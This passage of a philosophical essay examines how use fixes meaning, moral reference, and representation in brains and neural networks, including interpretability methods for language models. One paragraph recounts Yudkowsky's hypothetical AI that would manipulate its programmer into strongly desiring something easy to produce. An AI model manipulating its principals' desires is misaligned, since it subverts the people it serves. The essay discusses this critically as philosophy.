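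This is a good answer to Sawin. Bob's question is about the liquid in front of him, so he can look at the liquid and doesn't have to consult his future verdict. We use the verdict only to explain why his word is about that liquid and not another.

It is a weaker answer to Dai. We would call a procedure for calculating a digit of pi perfect because it gives the right digit. Pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and that definition and decimal notation settle what each digit is. Someone who knows the definition but can't calculate means the same by "the trillionth digit" as someone who can. If a cosmic ray upset the calculation, we would count removing the fault as a refinement only because we already knew what the calculation was for. Boghossian similarly points out that people may always be right about whether they are in pain, but nobody concludes that their judgements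 put them in pain.

The mushroom detector differs from pi because the gatherer may have no definition of what she is looking for. She is guided by her wish not to be ill, her knowledge, and what happens when she eats. But if her aim and the mushrooms' properties already determine when picking one is worthwhile, they also determine what her detector should respond to. Refining the detector is then how she discovers what it should respond to, and we could describe its content without mentioning the refinements.

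Refinement would matter more where her aims don't determine what the detector should pick out. Suppose she wants mushrooms that are "good for the family", and has never considered one that is nourishing but gives children vivid dreams. She could refine her detector to include or exclude it, and either change might satisfy her. Her choice may settle what her detector is about from then on, but it is hard to see how it could also settle whether she was mistaken when she picked one the year before.

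## What "right" means if use fixes meaning

The gatherer may also wonder whether it is right to serve her family a nourishing mushroom that gives children vivid dreams. Her wish to avoid illness doesn't answer this, because the question is partly about which wishes she ought to act on. Questions like this led Wei Dai to write about calculators. He wanted to know what people mean by "right" when they argue about morality, such as when they reject a moral theory because some of its conclusions are obviously wrong.

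Dai supposed that a human mind is a computation, and imagined separating out the part that handles moral arguments. This part is a program, which may differ from person to person. It takes in a list of moral arguments, considers them, and outputs a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. Dai asked whether the program is more like A, the calculator, or B, the cipher. If our way of handling "right" corresponds to some mathematical object, or to anything else outside us, then "right" means that thing. But if our responses are random, or depend chaotically on trivial details such as the order and wording of the arguments, then they correspond only to themselves, and "right" means nothing, at least to the part of the mind that considers moral arguments. Nobody knows yet which case is ours, so Dai concluded that we don't know what "right" means.

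As the cipher showed, correspondence is too easy to find, because any program with definite outputs matches the function it computes. Dai's remark about order suggests a stricter test, which is whether the output stays the same when the inputs are reordered. Program A passes because it gives the same total whichever number comes first. Five moral arguments can come in 120 orders, and a person whose verdict changed with the order would be responding to more than the arguments. But someone who answers "wrong" to every question would also pass, and failing the test wouldn't prove that "right" has no meaning. A kitchen scale whose reading depends on where the flour sits still measures weight, though badly, and we can say so because we know what the scale is for.

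Dai's conclusion is also more plausible as a claim about what "right" refers to than about what it means. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, points out that we can think of Hitler as a former leader of Germany or as the most evil person of his century. Both descriptions refer to the same man, but they play different roles in thought. Someone can understand the second description without knowing whom it refers to.

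### A question that stays the same

Dai was criticising an account by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the parable about artificial addition. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky begins with planning. If it is right to save a child on a railway track, it is right to flip the switch that stops the train, to pull the string that flips the switch, and to press the button that pulls the string. A simple planning machine could reason in the same way. It would label every situation in which the child lives, then pass the label back to whatever leads there. It would also spread a second label forward from the things it can do, and it would have a plan where the two labels met.

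In this machine, the first label stands for leading to the child's survival. Yudkowsky thinks "should" stands for a similar but much longer computation in people. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and many other things, including the arguments that would change the speaker's mind about the rest. People all use this computation without being able to write it down.

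Yudkowsky denies that rightness is a physical ingredient of events, but he thinks moral judgements can still be true. Suppose people looking at any group of objects automatically noticed the remainder after dividing their number by five. A group of 17 would look the same to them in this respect as a group of two. They would be wrong to think the remainder was a physical property of the objects, like electric charge, but they could truly say that it was two and not three.

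On this account, "right" is a function of only the situation being judged, not of the speaker's current opinions. If a pill made Yudkowsky want to kill people, he might do it, but killing people would not become right. *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) illustrates this with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", one works out what 2 + 3 is, while the other works out what it will itself display, so any number the second displays is correct. Yudkowsky holds that people deciding what to do resemble the first calculator.

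His example of a device like the second is an AI that aims to give its programmer whatever the programmer wants. It assigns 20 points to a world with 20 units of something the programmer weakly desires, and 60 points to a world with 30 units of something strongly desired. Such an AI would have reason to make the programmer strongly desire something easy to produce, perhaps iron atoms, and then produce a lot of it. People don't look forward to such a future, which is some evidence that "right" doesn't mean "whatever I will end up wanting".

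If "right" refers to a fixed question, a person can be mistaken about the answer, but it is hard to say which question that is. A philosopher who commented on Yudkowsky's posts objected that the physical facts about a brain may fit many idealized computations. Suppose one series of arguments would convince Bob of one opinion about the mushroom, and another would convince him just as firmly of the opposite. Neither opinion seems to be the real output of the computation he started with. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by relying on such an extrapolation only as far as it is coherent, but then the meaning of "right" may be less fixed than that of "2 + 3".

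Will Sawin raised another difficulty in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*. He asked how someone who defines "should" by a long list of human values chose those values. If they listed whatever seemed morally important, then "should" has more to do with *important* than with the list, which is a theory about what is important. Two people with different lists could then have different theories of the same thing, and we would have to explain what makes it the same.

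### The part of the mind that acts

One explanation is that both people's judgements have the same effect. A commenter on Dai's calculator post noted that we know fairly well how people use moral judgements, because people usually do what they think is moral. If a symbol's use determines its meaning, then "right" means roughly "to be done", and little about its meaning is left to explain.

Dai objected that if the user alone determines meaning, a moral judgement has its usual meaning even when something as random as a hailstorm produces it. He didn't see why he should identify with the part of himself that uses moral judgements rather than the part that produces them. He granted that identifying with the part that uses them makes it easier to "solve the problem of meta-ethics", but he thought the solution wasn't very interesting or useful. He added that he might be wrong.

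We can test this complaint with success semantics. The gatherer wants a meal that won't make her ill, and her judgement that a mushroom is edible leads her to eat it, so we can say what has to be true for her action to succeed. Her judgement that it is right to serve the mushroom leads her to serve it, but we need to know which desire this fulfils.

- If it is the desire to serve the mushroom, she succeeds whenever the plate reaches the table, and her judgement can hardly ever be false.
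- If it is the desire to keep her children healthy, "right" means "healthy for the children". But she could sensibly doubt whether it was right to serve healthy mushrooms that she had stolen.
- If it is the desire to do what is right, she succeeds if and only if serving the mushroom is right. This is true, but it explains "right" by using "right".

So Dai had good reason to complain. If we describe only how the user gets from judgement to action, we can't tell when the judgement is mistaken.

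But the producer alone doesn't fix the meaning either. Dai mentions a bot like Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist by turning people's remarks into questions. If such a bot sometimes printed "murder is wrong", we couldn't study its algorithm to find out when that sentence is true. Suppose we improved the bot until it printed "wrong" for all and only the actions that cause pain. If nothing ever acted on its output or took it as a reason, we would have built a detector for painful actions, and it would be odd to credit it with an opinion about what anyone should do.

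### Wedgwood's route from role to reference

In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), the British philosopher Ralph Wedgwood argues that a moral term's role in practical reasoning gives the term its meaning and also determines which property or relation, if any, the term stands for.

Wedgwood starts with the idea that one action is better than another, all things considered. Let B(*x*, *y*) be the thought that *x* is a better thing for me to do now than *y*. As Sinclair explains, Wedgwood thinks that a single basic rule governs this thought:

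accepting B(*x*, *y*) commits one to intending to do *x* rather than *y*, if one does either.

"Commits" here means that if it is rational to accept the thought, then it is rational to have the intention, at least when the question comes up. If the gatherer thinks throwing the mushroom away is better than serving it, but still intends to serve it, she is being irrational. Understanding "better" means being disposed to follow the rule without deriving it from anything more basic.

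Wedgwood gets from this rule to a reference in much the same way as the inference rules for "and" determine when a sentence containing "and" is true. Those rules must never lead from truth to falsehood. An intention can't be true, but Wedgwood assumes that it can be correct or incorrect. He then looks for the relation that would make the rule both valid and complete. The rule is valid if, whenever B(*x*, *y*) is true, the intention to do *x* rather than *y* is the only correct one. It is complete if that intention is correct only when B(*x*, *y*) is true. Putting these together,

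B(*x*, *y*) is true if and only if it is correct to intend *x* rather than *y*, and a mistake to intend *y* rather than *x*.

According to Wedgwood, the relation that fits this description is that of being a better thing to do.

A theory of this kind can explain why moral words are hard to define. The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that, for any definition of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether what fits it is good. The question stays open if accepting that something is good commits us to an intention or some other motive, and accepting an ordinary description doesn't. A rational person can say "So what?" on hearing that an action is unpleasant, but can't easily say it after agreeing that the action is wrong. Yudkowsky explains Moore's point differently. He compares asking why happiness is good to asking why 4 = 4, because he thinks "good" and the long computation are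 two names for one thing, although nobody can write the computation out and see this.

Laura and François Schroeter objected in 2003 that a person can follow Wedgwood's rule perfectly without being sensitive to any property of actions. For example, the gatherer might toss a coin to decide which action is "better", and always intend to do the one the coin selects. Her use of the word then gives us no reason to interpret it as standing for a real relation between actions. This objection is close to Dai's complaint about the hailstorm.

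Wedgwood's defence is that we have separate reasons to think that moral words refer to something, and that the rule only determines what they refer to. Sinclair replies that two concepts could then have exactly the same rule, and take exactly the same abilities to understand, even though only one of them referred to a real property. He finds this implausible. A defender of the weak reading of the forum comment might not, since Putnam's two words for water also refer to different things even though everything that goes on inside their users is the same. But Wedgwood can't make this reply, because he wants the role alone to determine what a word refers to. He also needs to explain what makes an intention correct. A belief is correct if it is true, but intentions have no equally obvious standard, and if a correct intention is just an intention to do the better thing, the account is circular.

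### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a case that counts against looking for the answer on the producer's side. They were arguing against the view that "right", like "water", refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" as we do, to decide what to do. In Sinclair's version, a person on Earth and her twin are exact duplicates from the skin in. The main cause of thoughts about rightness is a property C on Earth, which concerns the consequences of actions, and a different property D on Moral Twin Earth, which concerns duties.

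Suppose a man has promised a dying friend that he will spend the friend's savings on a monument, and a hospital needs the money. Giving the money to the hospital has C but not D. A woman from Earth says that this would be right, and her twin says that it wouldn't. If each woman's word "right" refers to the property that causes its use, both statements are true and the women don't disagree. If they both called the gift right, they wouldn't agree either, because only the Earth woman's statement would be true.

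Both results are hard to accept. If chemists from Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth were arguing about whether "water" contains hydrogen, they would stop once they learned they had been talking about two liquids. But the women arguing about the hospital would still want to know what the man should do with the money after learning about C and D, so their shared use of "right" seems to matter more than the different causes behind it. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) likewise argues that moral terms differ from names for natural kinds in at least one crucial respect, although both purport to refer and have definitions that people must discover.

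Dai describes a similar case in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*. Two members of an institute's board are debating what kind of AI to build. One thinks morality consists of duties and says they should build an AI that follows duties. The other thinks only consequences matter and says they should build one that maximizes good results. If each used "should" to mean what their own theory recommends, both could be right, and they would have nothing to debate. Dai suggests asking the first member whether the two really agree. That member would probably say no, and would then have to admit that this definition wasn't what they meant by "should". Dai also suggests that a disagreement is substantive if it implies a difference in what to do in at least one possible situation.

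This criterion is too generous as it stands. Two gatherers who each want the last mushroom differ over what to do with it, but neither has to think the other believes anything false. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people may also really disagree while meaning different things by a word, because they may be negotiating how to use it. The women from the two planets might be doing this with "right". If so, their quarrel shows that the word's role matters, but not that they share a concept.

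Two groups can both use a word to guide action, and apply it differently, without disagreeing. Suppose people in one country call it rude to leave food on the plate, and people in another call it rude to finish everything. Both groups use "rude" to guide their behaviour, but a traveller would conclude that manners differ, not that one country is mistaken. In *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, Tristram McPherson describes practical norms as the ones that settle what to do, in a way that the rules of etiquette don't. The intuition about Moral Twin Earth seems to depend on this kind of authority. If "right" there were only a matter of manners, most of us would no longer feel that the two women disagree.

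With that qualification, "right" is the best case for the strong reading of the forum comment. It suggests that a shared role can keep content the same even when the surroundings differ, whereas Putnam's example suggested that different surroundings can give two states with the same role different content.

### Whether a role can pick anything out

Even if the two women mean the same thing, at most one of them is correct about the hospital, and we can't work out which from the role they share. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether two words could have exactly the same role in guiding action and still refer to different properties. If they couldn't, the role of "right" fixes its reference, as Wedgwood claims, and we need an explanation of how it does so.

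If two words could have the same role but different references, that would be a problem for anyone who believes that reality itself favours some ways of acting. Suppose our word is "ought", and another community has a word "ought*" with the same role but a different reference. We ought to give the money to the hospital, and we ought* to build the monument. We might then ask which word should guide us. But if "should" means "ought", the answer will probably favour our word, and if it means "ought*", the answer will probably favour theirs. We wanted to ask which word is better in some further sense, and we seem to have no words for that question.

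Expressivists avoid the problem by denying that "right" has to refer to a property the way "water" refers to a liquid. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Allan Gibbard (2009) holds that normative beliefs are states of planning or, more generally, restrictions on such states. Thinking that the man should give the money to the hospital is, roughly, planning to do so if one were in his position. The woman from Earth and her twin disagree because they have incompatible plans for the same situation. An expressivist can still say that "giving the money is right" is true if and only if giving the money is right, but this follows from what "true" means and doesn't link "right" to anything that explains its use.

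The most familiar objection to expressivism, from the British philosopher Peter Geach, is that people use moral words in sentences that don't express approval or disapproval. Someone who says "if it's wrong to serve this mushroom, it's wrong to sell it" hasn't condemned either action. Gibbard answers with pairs (*w*, *h*), where *w* is a complete way the world might be and *h* is a complete plan for every situation.

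- "It's wrong to serve it" rules out every pair whose plan permits serving it.
- The conditional rules out every pair whose plan forbids serving it but permits selling it.

In all the remaining pairs, the plan forbids selling the mushroom. So anyone who accepts both sentences is committed to thinking that it's wrong to sell it, and the argument is valid without referring to a property of wrongness. Critics reply that this assumes that permitting an action and forbidding it are inconsistent states of mind, which is part of what an expressivist has to explain.

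Expressivists also have to explain what it means to be mistaken about what is right. Simon Blackburn, whose version of success semantics appeared earlier, suggests that to worry that one of my moral views is mistaken is to worry that I would give it up if I improved my outlook in ways I would endorse. This is very close to the forum comment, which ties a detector's content to how the detector should be, as far as the agent can see. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan pointed out an awkward consequence, which is that some of my convictions may be so stable that no improvement I would endorse could remove them. I can think that another person's stable convictions are false, but on Blackburn's account I can't make sense of the thought that my own might be.

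### Verdicts that set the aim

The comment about concept-detectors has the same problem with "right", but it has an answer for most other detectors. The cook can be wrong about a mushroom even if she would never find out, because her detector serves an aim, a meal that won't make her ill, and the mushroom can defeat that aim whatever her detector outputs. The detector's link to action gives it content through this aim. If we described only how her hand moves towards whatever the detector picks out, we couldn't tell which of its responses were errors, just as we couldn't tell from the serving alone when it is right to serve a mushroom.

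This also explains why the cook and the wool-dyer don't disagree. The cook rejects the poisonous lookalike and the dyer keeps it, and each may call what she keeps "a good one". Once they have explained what they want mushrooms for, they have nothing left to argue about. The women discussing the hospital can explain their aims fully and still argue, because each thinks the other has the wrong aim. They may point to the sick people who need treatment or the friend who trusted a promise, and they may feel guilty about ignoring either. But whether these appeals or the guilt show a verdict was mistaken depends on how much weight such things should have, which is what the women were arguing about.

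## Evidence from brains and neural networks on detection without use

In the arguments about the gatherer, we knew what set off her detector and what she did when it fired. An experimenter has to find out both, usually by different methods. Recording a state while the surroundings change shows what the state responds to. To learn what the rest of the system does with the state, the experimenter usually has to change the state and see what happens. In brains and in artificial neural networks, the two methods sometimes give different results.

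### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers apply the word "representation". It distinguishes four properties an internal state can have. The state may carry information about something in the world, meaning the two are statistically dependent. The information may be useful for the agent's goals. It may be in a usable format, so that other parts of the system could read it. And the system may actually use it, in which case the state affects what happens next.

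A state can have some of these features without the others. A rat's brain may carry information about the texture of a maze's walls, which doesn't help the rat find cheese but would be useful if it wanted to climb out. The cells at the back of the eye carry useful information about which object is in view, but a simple reading of their activity can't extract it. A state could also carry useful information in an easily readable format without affecting what the animal does.

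Researchers use three notions of representation, according to a review by Baker and colleagues. Under the most permissive notion, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter notion also requires the information to be useful or usable. The third requires the system to use the state. Baker and colleagues think each notion suits different research, so they don't single one out as correct.

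If carrying information were all that mattered, it would be hard to say what most of the visual system is for. Suppose *r* is the activity of the retina and a later stage of vision computes *s* from *r* alone. For any object *x*, the mutual information between them obeys

I(*x*; *s*) ≤ I(*x*; *r*),

so the later stage can't carry more information about the object than the retina did. What it can add is a better format. Researchers often test for this with a linear decoder, which multiplies each cell's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a linear decoder can tell faces from other things, the next stage of the brain probably could too. Whether it does is a separate question. Usability also depends on the reader, as it did for the spy's correspondent who could decode program B's output.

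The review illustrates error with the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that an outlet produces exactly the same activity in this region as a face. If representing is only carrying information, the region represents *face or outlet* and is right both times, which is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Baker and colleagues point out that we can call the response to an outlet a misrepresentation once we assume that the region's task is to identify other people. (They note that the case is only illustrative, since the study behind it did find differences between the region's responses to faces and to face-like objects.)

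An error could also occur if the activity for faces and outlets did differ, but only in a way that a complicated decoder could detect. If the rest of the brain decodes the region's activity linearly, it will sometimes mistake an outlet for a face. In both versions of the example, however, the researcher sets the standard of correctness by assuming a task or a decoder. Someone who thought the region's task was to find two dots above a line would count its response to the outlet as correct.

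There is better evidence that the brain uses this region. Stimulating it electrically makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. But evidence that the brain uses a region doesn't always settle what the region represents, as the dispute about the frog showed.

Actual use is also too strict a requirement for some purposes. Someone may memorise a foreign phrase by its sound alone and be unable to use it until they learn the language. A researcher who counted only states in use would overlook the stored phrase, though it may help to explain how the person learned. Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference which notion of representation they had in mind and which they relied on in print. Some thought in terms of use but published claims about usability, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll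 was small and informal, but the pattern makes sense because use is harder to demonstrate than usability.

### Stimulating and silencing parts of a monkey's brain

Some of the best-known experiments on use concern judgements of motion. A monkey watches a field of dots, some of which move together in one direction while the rest move at random. It reports the overall direction by looking at one of two targets, and gets a drink if it is right. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that clusters of cells in the brain's middle temporal area (MT) fire faster when the dots move in the cells' preferred direction and slower when the dots move the opposite way.

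Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, passed a weak electric current through such clusters while monkeys did this task. The monkeys chose the stimulated cluster's preferred direction more often. The cells' activity must have affected the judgement, because the current changed that activity without changing the dots. Confusion alone would not explain the result, because it would have caused mistakes in both directions.

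The effect of the current resembles that of adding more dots moving in the preferred direction. Let *c* be the percentage of dots moving together, counted as negative if they move the opposite way, and let *s* be the extra percentage that would have the same effect as the current. A standard curve for choices of this kind is

P(preferred direction) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*c* + *s*))),

where *k* measures how sensitive the monkey is to motion. Take *k* = 0.2 and *s* = 10, which are invented values. If all the dots move at random, the current raises the proportion of choices for the preferred direction from 50 to about 88 per cent. If 10 per cent of the dots move the opposite way, it raises the proportion from about 12 to 50 per cent, exactly cancelling the real motion. A small push matters most when the motion is hard to judge, and Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), in *Microstimulation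 in visual area MT*, accordingly used displays near the limit of what the monkeys could detect.

Stimulation shows that a state can influence a decision, but not that the decision normally depends on it. Removing the state helps test that dependence. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report that chemical damage to MT impaired monkeys' judgements of motion. They also found that MT cells were sensitive enough to the motion to account for the monkeys' performance.

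Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) during the motion task, and also temporarily silenced each area. The firing of LIP cells closely resembled a running total of the evidence, and variations in it correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices. Silencing LIP had no measurable effect on the monkeys' decisions, though someone who had only the recordings might have concluded that the decision took place there. Silencing MT made their judgements worse. A summary from the team's department at UT Austin, *Dr Alex Huk publishes in Nature*, suggests that such decision signals may reflect secondary processes.

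Later work makes LIP a less clear case of detection without use. According to *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, some studies that silenced LIP on one side of the brain found that monkeys chose targets on that side more often, while another found no effect. Electrical stimulation of LIP can also change which direction a monkey reports and how long it takes to decide. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports, from experiments with four monkeys, that silencing the area does cause deficits but that the monkeys compensate for them. A silenced area may have had a job that another area can take over, just as a gatherer who catches a cold and still picks the right mushrooms by sight may have relied on her nose before.

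The same area may matter for one task and not another. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* notes that silencing LIP made monkeys less likely to look towards the affected side when they could freely choose either target, although it hadn't affected their judgements of motion. Even within MT, some activity that predicts a choice may not help cause it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* addresses this by measuring how well activity in MT and another visual area predicts a monkey's choices before and after silencing the local cells.

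The experiments best support a fairly narrow conclusion, that a strong correlation between a state and a decision is poor evidence that the decision depends on that state. Neander could accept this and still say that cells in LIP represent something, if selection favoured them for responding to it. Millikan would ask which later mechanism needs the cells, and for what. The experiments help answer Millikan's question, but they don't show that it is the right question to ask about content.

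### Harding's three conditions

Artificial neural networks are easier to test than brains. They pass numbers through layers of simple units, and a researcher can read or change any of the numbers. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity R in a network represents a property P of its input:

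1. R carries information about P.
2. The system uses this information to perform the task in question.
3. It is possible for R to misrepresent P.

Suppose a network has to choose between "is" and "are", and P is the property of having a plural subject. Researchers can test the information condition by training a probe, a small classifier, to read P from the network's activity. But even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the network uses the information. To test for use, they can change R so that it indicates a singular subject and see whether the network switches to "is". For beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar test of whether a model's behaviour gets worse as the supposed belief becomes less accurate.

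Harding's conditions make representation relative to a task. By this standard, the activity in LIP might represent the coming choice when a monkey chooses freely, but not when it judges motion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less explanatory. The objection is partly convincing, since the gatherer uses one detector for picking, sorting and cooking, and it would be odd to say she has three representations. But the examples of the eater and the threader showed that what a detector is about can depend on which tasks it serves, so we can't leave the task out of the account entirely.

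The same 2025 paper also rejects the third condition. Harding had argued, as Nicholas Shea does, that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone, so a test for whether a state is a representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation. That may be right for such a test, but a theory of what the state is about still has to specify when the state is wrong, and the first two conditions don't determine this. A state that carries information about edible mushrooms usually also carries information about mushrooms in general and about damp ground, and a system could be using any of these.

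### What activates a feature and what the feature does

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between detection and use in thousands of detectors inside language models, which are networks that repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The detectors were features, small components of a model's activity. Some were single neurons, and others were directions in the activity, each a fixed combination of many neurons. Researchers find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few active features at a time.

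Researchers often label such features automatically by collecting the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and asking another language model what they have in common. This method describes the strongest part of a feature's firing set. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared it with two methods based on the feature's effects. Vocabulary projection uses the model's final layer to calculate directly which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Token change turns the feature up while the model processes 32 random pieces of text, and records which tokens' scores change most. In each case, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

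The team tested the descriptions on about 12,000 features from four models (Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-2 small). In the input test, a language model used a description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average.

In the output test, the researchers turned up a feature while its model continued three short openings, such as "I think". They did this at four strengths, which gave 12 short texts. They set the strengths using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare an agent's old and new models. They then made two more sets of 12 by turning up other features chosen at random. A language model acting as judge had to pick which of the three sets fitted the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

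Descriptions based on activating text did better than those from either of the other methods on the input test and worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. On the input test, for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, activating text scored 85.6 per cent, token change 74.0 and vocabulary projection 71.2. On the output test, for features in Gemma-2's residual stream (the running total of activity that each layer adds to), activating text scored 49.2 per cent, token change 54.9 and vocabulary projection 56.5. The 95 per cent margin on each of these last three scores is 2.2 points, so the difference between token change and vocabulary projection, the two methods based on effects, could be due to chance.

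Combining information about causes and effects usually worked best on both tests. On the input test for Gemma-2's residual stream, combining activating text with vocabulary projection scored 66.9 per cent, about ten points more than activating text alone. The exception was the input test for Llama-3.1 8B Instruct's neurons. There, writing several descriptions from activating text and keeping the best scored 89.8 per cent, against 86.2 for a combination of all three basic methods. All four models are small compared with the leading systems of 2026, so the differences may not be the same size in newer models.

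One feature responds mainly to text about business and financial competition, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. These descriptions fit together because people write about trade wars and bidding wars. The team also compared, by hand, descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features that had passed both tests. In 41 cases, activating text and vocabulary projection gave much the same description. In 23, the two described complementary aspects of the feature, as with business and war. In another 23, the description based on effects was a more general version of the one based on causes. In the other 13, the descriptions had no clear relation.

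Studying what causes a feature to activate also revealed little about features that seemed never to activate. These "dead" features made up as much as 29 per cent of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of them and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 576 features, and in 423 of those cases the successful prompt was a start marker followed by a single token. The firing set that a researcher observes therefore depends on which texts the researcher tried.

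These results show that a feature's causes and effects often need different descriptions, but they don't show which description gives its content. On a producer-based theory, the business feature might be about competition. Success semantics suggests instead that its content is roughly *the text is about to mention war*. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the token that actually comes next, so making "war" more likely helps when "war" follows. On this view, the feature misfires just before "trade agreement". The output test can't confirm this account, because it records which words a feature promotes, not whether they would have been correct. The test also turns the feature up artificially, and the feature's ordinary effects may be subtler.

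### When two networks agree

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the evidence can't support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that AI models become more alike inside as they grow because they all approximate one underlying reality. It is relevant here because, if different networks independently arrived at the same internal organisation, that might seem to settle what their states are about.

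The evidence comes from comparing patterns of similarity. For a network *f*, let K_f(*x*, *y*) measure how similar its activity is for inputs *x* and *y*. Another network *g* is aligned with *f* if K_g gives a similar pattern over the same inputs. For example, each network might respond in nearly the same way to photographs of the edible mushroom and the lookalike, but quite differently to a photograph of a wet leaf. We can't infer from this agreement whether either network represents a species, a shape, a colour or the way people photograph mushrooms. If one network fails to distinguish the two mushrooms, the other may fail too, and we couldn't tell from the comparison that this was a mistake.

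Landau and Keren also report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the apparent alignment disappeared, though some similarities at a more local level remained. Landau and Keren recommend studying what later parts of a network do with a state, since most responses to the disjunction problem rely on function.

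### Swapping states to test an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a precise way to test whether a state plays the role of a particular step in an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of things and has to say whether the relation within each pair, same or different, matches across the pairs. The answer is yes for two circles followed by two stars, and also for a circle and a square followed by a star and a moon, since the shapes differ within each pair.

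One algorithm for this task computes a variable B₁, which says whether the first pair match, and a variable B₂, which says whether the second pair match. It answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂. A network could compute B₁ with two units whose activities are

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂),  *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are numbers standing for the first two shapes. The two activities are equal, at zero, exactly when the shapes match. So the units together could play the role of B₁, though neither does so alone.

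To find out whether they do, a researcher can swap their activity between two inputs:

- First run the network on two circles followed by a star and a moon. The first pair match and the second don't, so the answer should be "no".
- Then run it on an input whose first pair differ, and record *h*₁ and *h*₂.
- Run the first input again, but force *h*₁ and *h*₂ to take the recorded values. If they play the role of B₁, the network should now treat both pairs as different and answer "yes".

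Researchers repeat this with many inputs and count how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. A perfect score on this measure, interchange intervention accuracy, means that the network and the algorithm respond to swaps in the same way. More generally, let L be the network, H the algorithm, *i* a change to the network and ω(*i*) the corresponding change to the algorithm. If τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, H is a causal abstraction of L only if

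τ(result of running L with *i*) = result of running H with ω(*i*).

We get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate and then change the algorithm.

By Harding's conditions, a state that passes this test seems to carry information about sameness, and the network uses that information. The test is also stricter than silencing a brain area, because researchers must predict which answer each change should produce. But Geiger and colleagues assume that the network's inputs and outputs already stand for shapes and answers, and use the algorithm to explain only what the states in between stand for.

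### Any algorithm in any network

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in a separate group of units. In experiments with the same-or-different task, Geiger and others found the algorithm only after rotating the activity of a layer, which means describing it along new directions that each combine many units. Once researchers allow translations like this, they have to decide which ones are too complicated to count.

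Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test rules out almost no algorithms if any translation between network and algorithm is allowed. Under their theorem, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some translation. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, every layer can be in a state that leads to any given answer, the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and the network solves the task.

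Roughly, the theorem holds because every input leaves its own trace in every layer. A complicated enough translation can map each trace to the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. It can also match each swap with a state that leads to the required answer. This resembles Putnam's argument about rocks, but Chalmers's reply about other inputs doesn't block it, because the theorem already covers swaps between inputs.

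Sutter and colleagues also trained translations to see whether the problem arises in practice. On a version of the same-or-different task, a flexible translation achieved over 80 per cent accuracy in untrained networks with random connections. They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable connections. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom found a mushroom. Tom gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million connections learn this task, yet flexible translations matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before the models had any training. The untrained models could hardly have been using the order of the names to solve a task they couldn't solve, so the translation must have supplied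 much of the structure.

As the largest of these models learned the task, simpler translations began to work, though linear ones came close to a perfect match only after training had finished. On the same-or-different task, the flexible translations failed for one algorithm, which starts by copying the first item. Their accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the translations weren't powerful enough. So a match is better evidence about a network when the translation is simple. But nobody has shown exactly how simple it must be, and some networks seem to store information in ways that no linear translation captures.

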